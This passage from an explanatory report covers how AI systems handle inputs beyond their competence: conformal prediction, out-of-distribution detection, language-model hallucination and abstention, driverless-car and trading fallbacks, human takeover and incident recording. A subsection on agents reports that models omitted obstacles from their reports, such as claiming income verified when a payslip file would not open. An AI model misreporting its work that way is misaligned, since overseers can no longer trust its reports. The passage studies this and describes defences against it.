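and the threshold becomes a weighted percentile of the scores. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, half the brain scans in the calibration data came from infants and half from adults, but infants make up only 5% of the patients in use. Each infant scan then has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each adult scan 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The price is precision, because 1,000 scans with these weights are worth only about 550 equally weighted ones.

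The method assumes that a given scan still implies the same diagnosis and only the mix of scans has changed. It cannot help with a new scanner if the calibration data contains no similar images to give more weight to. A developer who does not know the new mix can set the threshold for the worst case, which is safe but more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested mixtures of 26 kinds of data. The standard method missed its coverage target for some mixtures, while the worst-case threshold met it for all but was far too cautious.

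Slow drift calls for continuous monitoring. A developer can give recent cases more weight, or adjust the error allowance after each outcome. The second approach, adaptive conformal inference, tracks coverage as data drift, according to *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026). Its update rule is

new allowance = old allowance + γ(α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the correct answer and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 10% and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers the allowance by 0.9 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.1, so nine successes balance one miss. This works well for tomorrow's temperature. A lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out for the applicants it refused.

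In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) studied driving perception software that draws a box around each car or pedestrian. They used conformal prediction to add margins so that the enlarged box would contain the true one. They tested the method on three collections of road images, KITTI (1,589 predicted boxes), BDD (37,189) and CODA (4,931), and averaged the results over 100 random splits into 80% for calibration and 20% for evaluation.

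With margins of fixed width, the enlarged boxes contained the true ones in 75%, 74% and 72% of cases. The error allowance of 10% applied separately to each of the four coordinates that define a box, so the guarantee for the whole box was 1 − 4 × 10% = 60%. A 90% guarantee would need an allowance of 2.5% per coordinate, and wider margins. When Ries and colleagues scaled the margins to the software's uncertainty estimate for each object, coverage fell by two or three percentage points, but the boxes fitted more closely.

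The CODA experiment used a detector trained on BDD, so the images were unfamiliar to the detector. But the margins were calibrated on CODA images, so the experiment shows what recalibration can achieve on new roads. It does not test whether margins calibrated on familiar roads still work on new ones. The margins also don't protect pedestrians the detector misses altogether.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

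An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Three common kinds of score are based on distance, density and disagreement.

Distance detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, often using the network's internal features, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. The Mahalanobis distance D is

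D² = (z − μ)′Σ⁻¹(z − μ),

where z holds the features of the new input, μ their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary and vary together. Like the chemists' leverage, D measures distance relative to the spread of the training data. A strange input therefore gets a low score if it differs mainly in ways in which the training images already differ from one another.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found this weakness when they tested 40 detectors on skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial images. Some of the skin photographs contained ink marks or colour charts absent from the training images. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random foreign image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For the Mahalanobis detector, this score was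 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the skin lesions, than for black ink. The missed images mattered because black ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20.

Density detectors estimate how probable an input is under a model of the training data and flag it if the probability is low. They can fail badly when the background dominates an image. A nearly blank picture is easy to predict pixel by pixel, so a density model may rate it as more probable than a real X-ray. RealNVP, the density model that Anthony and colleagues tested, was also significantly worse at detecting ink in colours unlike those of the lesions.

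To measure ensemble disagreement, developers train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. If five networks give a mole melanoma probabilities ranging from 5% to 90%, a person should look at it. But the networks can also agree on a wrong answer, because they were all trained on the same photographs. If most of the photographs with a ruler in them showed melanomas, all five may give a high probability of melanoma to any mole next to a ruler.

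Anthony and colleagues compared 17 detection methods based on a network's internal features with 13, including ensembles, based on its final outputs or the layer just before them. Neither group was best throughout. Colour lowered the scores of the feature-based methods more, by an average of 7.1 points against 1.5 for the others. But on colour charts whose colours differed from those of the lesions, seven of the 17 feature-based methods scored above 90%, while nine of the other 13 scored below 60%. These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in a hospital, because the researchers reported each method at its best settings, and a hospital cannot tune a detector for marks it has not yet seen.

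Easy tests can overstate how well a system detects cases outside its boundary. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in separating 50 brain MRI scans from 50 other images, including ordinary photographs and X-rays. The test did not include brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which are more likely to reach such a system by mistake. Because the test used only 50 other images, even a detector that caught all of them could have a true miss rate of almost 6%.

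Conformal prediction can also set a detector's alarm threshold. A developer scores a set of normal cases and sets the threshold so that at most 5% of new normal cases trigger an alarm. This limits how many patients the system refuses unnecessarily, but doesn't guarantee a limit on how many images from outside the boundary the detector misses.

### When detection can be learned

The missing guarantee reflects a mathematical limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends the team's 2022 results, proves that detection is not learnable in general. Learnable here means that, as training data grow, some method's error rate gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable, whatever out-of-distribution data the method later receives.

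One obstacle is that unfamiliar cases can overlap with familiar ones. A chest X-ray from a patient with a new disease may look the same as one from a healthy patient, and no rule applied to the image can then tell them apart. Fang and colleagues showed that learning to detect unfamiliar cases can fail even without overlap, because the training data contain only familiar cases, and many different boundaries fit any finite number of those.

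Detection is learnable under narrower conditions. Fang and colleagues showed that when familiar and foreign data do not overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical help. A more useful result applies when a developer faces only a limited number of possible familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable if, for each of these, a single classifier can come close to the lowest possible error on familiar data and on every kind of foreign data at once.

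Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found more favourable conditions. Detection is learnable if a minimum gap always separates familiar from foreign inputs, or if the two do not overlap and the probability density of either changes smoothly. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known maximum size, developers can calculate in advance how many training cases are enough. Without that limit, the number depends on the unknown distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, showing that a lack of overlap is not always enough to make detection learnable.

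The gap condition applies far better to a holiday photograph sent to a brain scanner's software than to a slightly damaged scan. Fang and colleagues conclude that no one should expect a detector to work universally. A maker's claim that its product "detects out-of-distribution inputs" is therefore incomplete unless the maker states which kinds of input it tested and what share of each the product missed. For software that reads chest X-rays, the test inputs might include children's X-rays, images from an unlisted scanner, and diseases deliberately left out of the training data.

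## Whether language models know what they cannot answer

Almost any question resembles something in a language model's training text, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs will find few to flag. Users need the model to decline to answer when it would probably be wrong. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew the answer. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

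In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute hallucinations to how companies train models and how the field scores them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

### Why models guess

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer fits the model to a huge collection of text. The model learns grammar and spelling well because they follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow any pattern. If the date is missing from the collection, or appears once in an obituary, the model has little information from which to predict it, but it has still learned to produce sentences that state birthdays.

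Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem by comparing two tasks. One is generating statements. The other is sorting a mixture that is half valid statements and half random plausible errors. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts as valid every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They proved that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

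|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore often generate false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training data is an approximate minimum for a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The theorem behind this estimate includes corrections for sample size and the number of possible dates, but with a billion training examples they lower the minimum by only about one percentage point.

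Even so, false answers are not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else never invents a birthday, and developers train models further after pretraining partly to suppress such inventions. Kalai and colleagues think the inventions persist because of how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

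### A scoring rule for "I don't know"

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p)L.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores zero. A model with probability p of being correct then has a positive expected score from answering only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering raise the expected score only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives L = t/(1 − t).

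| Required confidence t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Its rule is the same as Chow's, except that t is the confidence required rather than the chance of error allowed.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that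 ranks models by accuracy would therefore give GPT-5 a lower score with the safeguard. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, the safeguard raises the average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28.

When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

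Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. The maker of a medical or banking product could put one in the product's standing instructions, but a model may respond to the wording and ignore the number. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 0.5 to 0.9, although a higher threshold should have made the models abstain more.

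Moon then made the task easier by telling the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they scored 0.037. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and the *Nature* results suggest that larger models react to the threshold. But a supplier who reports only that its product "abstains when unsure" has not shown that it abstains on the right questions.

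### Signals of uncertainty

A developer can also leave the decision to an ordinary program outside the model, which compares some measure of uncertainty with a threshold.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). This works best for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. In free text, the probability is split between different wordings. If a model gives 40% to "paracetamol" and 35% to "acetaminophen", it gives 75% to the same drug, but neither figure alone shows that confidence. Further training can also make the probabilities less reliable. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Moon found that overconfidence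 on such questions was on average nine percentage points higher after preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

Stated confidence is easier to obtain, since it needs only a second question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a whole number from 0 to 100. However, the model generates this number as it does any other text, and earlier studies cited by Moon found that it tends to be too high. It may also have little to do with whether the model answers. In Moon's tests, the models' answer rate was only six percentage points higher when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below.

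Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids the problem of wording if the program groups answers by meaning. This check would have caught the invented birthdays, because the three dates differed. It is less useful against consistent mistakes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always replied 2 or 3, although there is only one. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each question by the number of repetitions.

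A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal features, also called activations. These can contain information that never reaches the user. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually has no access to its activations, so only the supplier could build the probe.

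All of these signals need calibrating on questions with known answers, and conformal prediction can then set the threshold. The calibration may not carry over to other questions. Moon tested P(True), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own earlier answer is correct. A threshold on this signal beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5 when Moon calibrated it on the test questions themselves, but did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75 when Moon calibrated it on one trivia collection and applied it to another. A bank should therefore calibrate on its own customers' questions.

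### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer, however much the model has learned. For example, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some lack a vital detail or rest on a false premise, and others concern things that nobody knows or that changed after the model's training. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems and leaving only the final question. They counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, and measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

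Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another. Model size made hardly any difference, even between versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from. This training reduced abstention by an average of 24%, although it improved accuracy on answerable problems. The reasoning models often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before a definite final answer, though such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

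The likely explanation is again the reward, since this kind of training usually rewards correct final answers and includes few problems without one. The 24% figure is based on just two pairs of models, and the language model that classified the replies agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. A system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) that described when to abstain raised recall without causing many more needless abstentions.

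All of those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The website Live in the Future gives spring 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. It was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right and about 37 wrong, and declined about 6, so it gave about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The website wrongly reports this ratio as 1.51 because it divides 86 by 57. Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures do not rank current models, but they show how widely leading models can differ on this measure.

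Two proposals from 2026 would make such comparisons easier. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends that researchers publish abstention rates beside accuracy, because two models that are both 85% accurate behave very differently if one abstains on 5% of questions and the other on 40%. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, and reports that their behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. A hospital could run a simple version of this test by asking a clinical AI assistant for the dose of an invented drug.

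### Missing information in medicine

The near-zero recall in AbstentionBench came from MediQ, a set of medical questions that leave out details about the patient. Medical exams don't test whether a model recognizes a question it can't answer, because each case description contains enough information to choose an answer and one of the options is correct. Researchers can modify exam questions to test this by withholding a test result, or by deleting the correct option so that the right response is to say that none fits. A high exam score is weak evidence of how a model will handle these cases, and missing information is routine in clinics.

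Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) write in *The value of doubt* that language models often fail to recognise when clinical data are too limited for a definite diagnosis. They discuss ConfiDx, a model that a University of Minnesota team trained to recognise such cases. ConfiDx uses medical guidelines to detect uncertain cases and explain the uncertainty to the doctor, according to the university's *UMN Researchers Develop AI Framework to Identify Diagnostic Uncertainty*.

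In March 2026, an MIT-led team proposed a more general design, which the press called "humble AI". Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and the study's senior author, told MIT News that doctors now use AI as an oracle but could use it as a coach. Medical Economics (2026) describes modules that developers can add to existing systems, including an "Epistemic Virtue Score". When the system's confidence is low, it shows this and prompts the doctor to gather more information. For a patient with chest pain and no blood results, it might request the results before suggesting a diagnosis.

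Lange, a co-author, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the system should carry this burden because doctors cannot be expected to second-guess every fluent, reasonable-sounding recommendation. Disagreeing with one takes considerable effort, especially on a busy shift. The argument is sound, but the design depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model reports 95% confidence in diagnoses that are wrong a third of the time, a module that reads this confidence will rarely prompt anyone to question them. Any hospital could check for this by recording how often the system expresses uncertainty and comparing that with its accuracy and patient outcomes, as CancerConnect, a patient information site, suggests.

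### Agents that leave out obstacles

An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can fail to report missing information even if it never answers a question wrongly. Suppose a bank has an agent check an applicant's last 12 payslips, and one file will not open. If the agent checks the other 11 and reports that the income is verified, the loan officer has no reason to look further.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". The new models improved in other ways, such as taking fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but this did not make them more reliable at reporting obstacles.

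OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, so a company can do a good deal about the problem without retraining the model. But the behaviour then depends on the product, and a bank that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 Astra has to write and test such instructions itself. The bank can also use an ordinary program to compare the files the agent had to read with those it opened, which would reveal the missing payslip whatever the agent's report contained.

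### The cost of declining too often

A model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback tend both to decline questions they could answer and to confidently answer others that have no answer. In Moon's experiment, the models that abstained on 91% of questions were right on 35% to 61% when they had to answer everything. Since they answered only 9% when allowed to abstain, they must have abstained on roughly a quarter or more of the questions despite being able to answer them correctly.

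Whether extra caution is worthwhile depends on what happens to the questions the model declines. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions about medicines. With a low threshold, it answers 950 and gets 38 wrong. With a high threshold, it answers 600 and gets 6 wrong. The high threshold prevents 32 errors but sends 350 more questions to a pharmacist. At five minutes each, that takes about 29 hours, or 55 minutes for each error prevented. This is worthwhile if the questions concern chemotherapy doses, but not if they concern how to store tablets. Staff who receive too many needless referrals may also start approving them without proper checks, or replace the assistant with a general chatbot that has no threshold.

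A single confidence threshold for answering will be too strict for some questions and too lax for others, so the maker should vary it according to the harm a wrong answer could do. The model can often ask for missing information too. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking a question when the answer could change the outcome and otherwise proceeding on sensible assumptions. If a dog's owner asks something that depends on the dog's weight, asking for the weight is more useful than refusing or guessing.

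## Handing over control when the boundary is reached

A system that detects a case outside its boundary still has to respond to it. An assistant that declines a question about medicines can leave it to a pharmacist, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second it waits for help. Engineers call what the system does at this point its fallback. They have to decide in advance who or what takes over, and how long that will take.

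### Asking a person, or stopping

SAE's J3016 standard assigns responsibility for the fallback according to the level of automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person in the driver's seat must take over on request. At Level 4, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue, without human help. The car might pull into a lay-by or, if it can no longer steer, stop in its lane.

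UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated driving on motorways, sets the timing for Level 3 handovers. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, and then brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres during the wait and another 163 while braking. Takeover requests therefore suit limits the car can detect or predict half a kilometre ahead, such as the end of the motorway. If a lorry sheds its load 100 metres ahead, the car has to react without the driver.

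A driverless taxi cannot hand over to a driver on board, so it may send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant gives information or suggests a path, while the car keeps control of steering and braking. The assistant can be wrong, as the remote agent was in the Austin school-bus incident. A team large enough for an average day can also be far too small when one event makes many cars send requests at once. When a power cut in December 2025 put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests for confirmation. Waymo said the backlog delayed answers and contributed to congestion.

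Pulling over to stop can also do harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Clinical programs usually have more time to hand over control. When photographs of the eye are too poor for IDx-DR to analyse, the program returns no result, and staff retake them or send the patient to a specialist. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) describes a program that learns from past cases when a clinician's reading is more reliable than a diagnostic model's score, and refers only those cases. On UK breast-screening records, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration,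 missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians had made their readings earlier, as part of normal screening, so the result depends on their reading just as well when they see only the referred cases.

### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Runtime assurance uses a small program, which engineers can check thoroughly, to decide when to hand over control. Lui Sha described an influential version in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be a neural network, runs the system most of the time. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to a simple, safe controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

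For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor has to switch while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

d = vτ + v²/(2a).

Here v is the highest speed the car could reach before the brakes act, τ is the delay until they do (including the wait for the monitor's next check), and a is the deceleration. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the distance is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. The complex controller can issue any command at longer distances, and the car will still stop in time.

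The US Air Force has protected F-16 pilots in a similar way since 2014, with the pilot in the role of the complex controller. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up when the pilot has almost no time left to do so.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. On an icy road where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², the car needs 110 metres to stop, and a monitor set for 60 metres would switch far too late. The monitor also needs the obstacle's position. If it gets this from the same perception software as the complex controller, a single error can affect both, which is called a common-mode failure. A separate radar would help, although a very cautious monitor may then brake for harmless objects, such as an overhead sign.

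### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Trading firms have an easier job, because a computer can measure most of their limits exactly. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to a market. Before sending orders, their systems must block any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication. EU rules in force since January 2018 require a kill switch, a control that halts an algorithm and cancels its open orders at once, which the SEC rule does not mention. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, so a firm that uses it late may still own billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

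Knight Capital, a large US broker, had no working automatic stop on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, technicians had installed new order-routing software on seven of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and the eighth server still had the code for that function. An earlier change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so that server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

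Knight received 212 small customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The company lost more than $460 million.

An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers fail too. An automatic check against the $2 million limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately, without anyone diagnosing the fault. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the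 SEC's first case under the rule.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

A freeway closure is much harder to measure than an account balance. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars driving into closed areas. The first six incidents were in Phoenix in April, when cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving, began updating the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed cars that might be inside one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone.

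The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came after another software update, which Waymo had released on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Potter dates a three-car entry on US 101 near Burlingame to 5 November, but this may be the 9 November event.

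Also on 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while colleagues cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back to waiting with the other traffic. The police had no contact with the company before or after the incident.

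On 11 November, the California DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV called the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to a statement reprinted in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

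Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already completed the update for that recall on 6 November. At the end of the month, it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and keeping its cars off freeways.

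### Recognising a limit and responding to it

In some of these incidents, cars failed to recognise the boundary, while in others they recognised it but responded inadequately. A car that does not recognise a closure never begins its fallback, however good the fallback is, as happened at the Phoenix ramps. An earlier recall concerned the response to flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too deeply flooded to cross. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 also concerned the response, because cars that had stopped for a bus set off again too soon.

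Other cases are harder to classify. Waymo's filing on the Bay Area closures in May gives the cause as a failure to recognise the zone, a decision to put other hazards first, or both. The car's hesitation at the police traffic break suggests that its software had registered an obstruction, but the video cannot show whether the software had identified police officers holding back traffic or just a slow group of cars with a gap beside it.

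The right fix depends on this difference. Better cone detection does little if the car already detects cones but prioritises something else, and a better stopping manoeuvre is useless if the car's software doesn't determine that it should stop. The DMV therefore requires Waymo to show, before freeway service resumes, that its cars can both safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

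Banning self-driving cars from freeways replaces a boundary that they sometimes miss with one that they can check reliably. A car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway, but it has to perceive a row of cones that workers put out an hour ago. The ban also makes trips slower. Advance notice of planned roadworks could provide some of the same safety while disrupting fewer trips, but it would not help with debris or an unplanned police stop.

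### How well people take over

A takeover request works only if the driver can take control in time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people in non-emergency takeovers in a simulator at 70 mph. They typically took about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 after reading, but the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers, but a safe car also has to be designed for those who need longer.

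In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking back the wheel to steer steadily again. A driver can therefore take the wheel by the regulation's deadline and still be driving badly when the car reaches the roadworks.

Doctors have more time, but they face automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received deliberate errors in three cases. The average score was 84.9% with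 correct advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better alone.

Experience offers some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct rating for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

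These results matter most for errors that the system does not flag, because the doctor then sees a confident but wrong suggestion and may follow it. That risk does not arise when the program abstains and shows no suggestion. If the program reliably refers difficult cases, the doctor may also look less carefully at the rest.

Defenders of human backup reply that poor design causes much of this, and there is evidence for that. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over sooner when the request came as a sound or vibration, when they were not holding a phone, and when they had practised a takeover. Hospitals can ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the program's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded their opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, but this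 was true whether its advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

A hospital can test whether its handovers work by including deliberately wrong suggestions in training sessions and counting how many its doctors reject. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many threats they catch.

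## Recording failures and finding their causes

After a failed handover, investigators depend on what the system recorded at the time. Its designers therefore have to choose what to record before they know which failure investigators will need to explain.

### What the records contain

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings when it detects a crash. The US standard for these recorders requires five seconds of data before the impact, at two readings a second. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second for future cars. The readings can show that a car braked late, but not whether a person or software was driving. UN rules for automated driving therefore require a second device, which logs when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. To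 find out why the software braked late, investigators also need its sensor data. California law requires driverless cars to save this data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and requires companies to keep it for three years.

US securities markets have a much broader record. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, regulators spent months piecing together orders from the separate files of exchanges and brokers. The SEC responded in 2012 with a rule that created the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers now report every order for listed shares and options to one database, along with every change, cancellation, transfer and trade that follows. Timestamps and linking codes let a regulator follow an order from the customer to the final trade.

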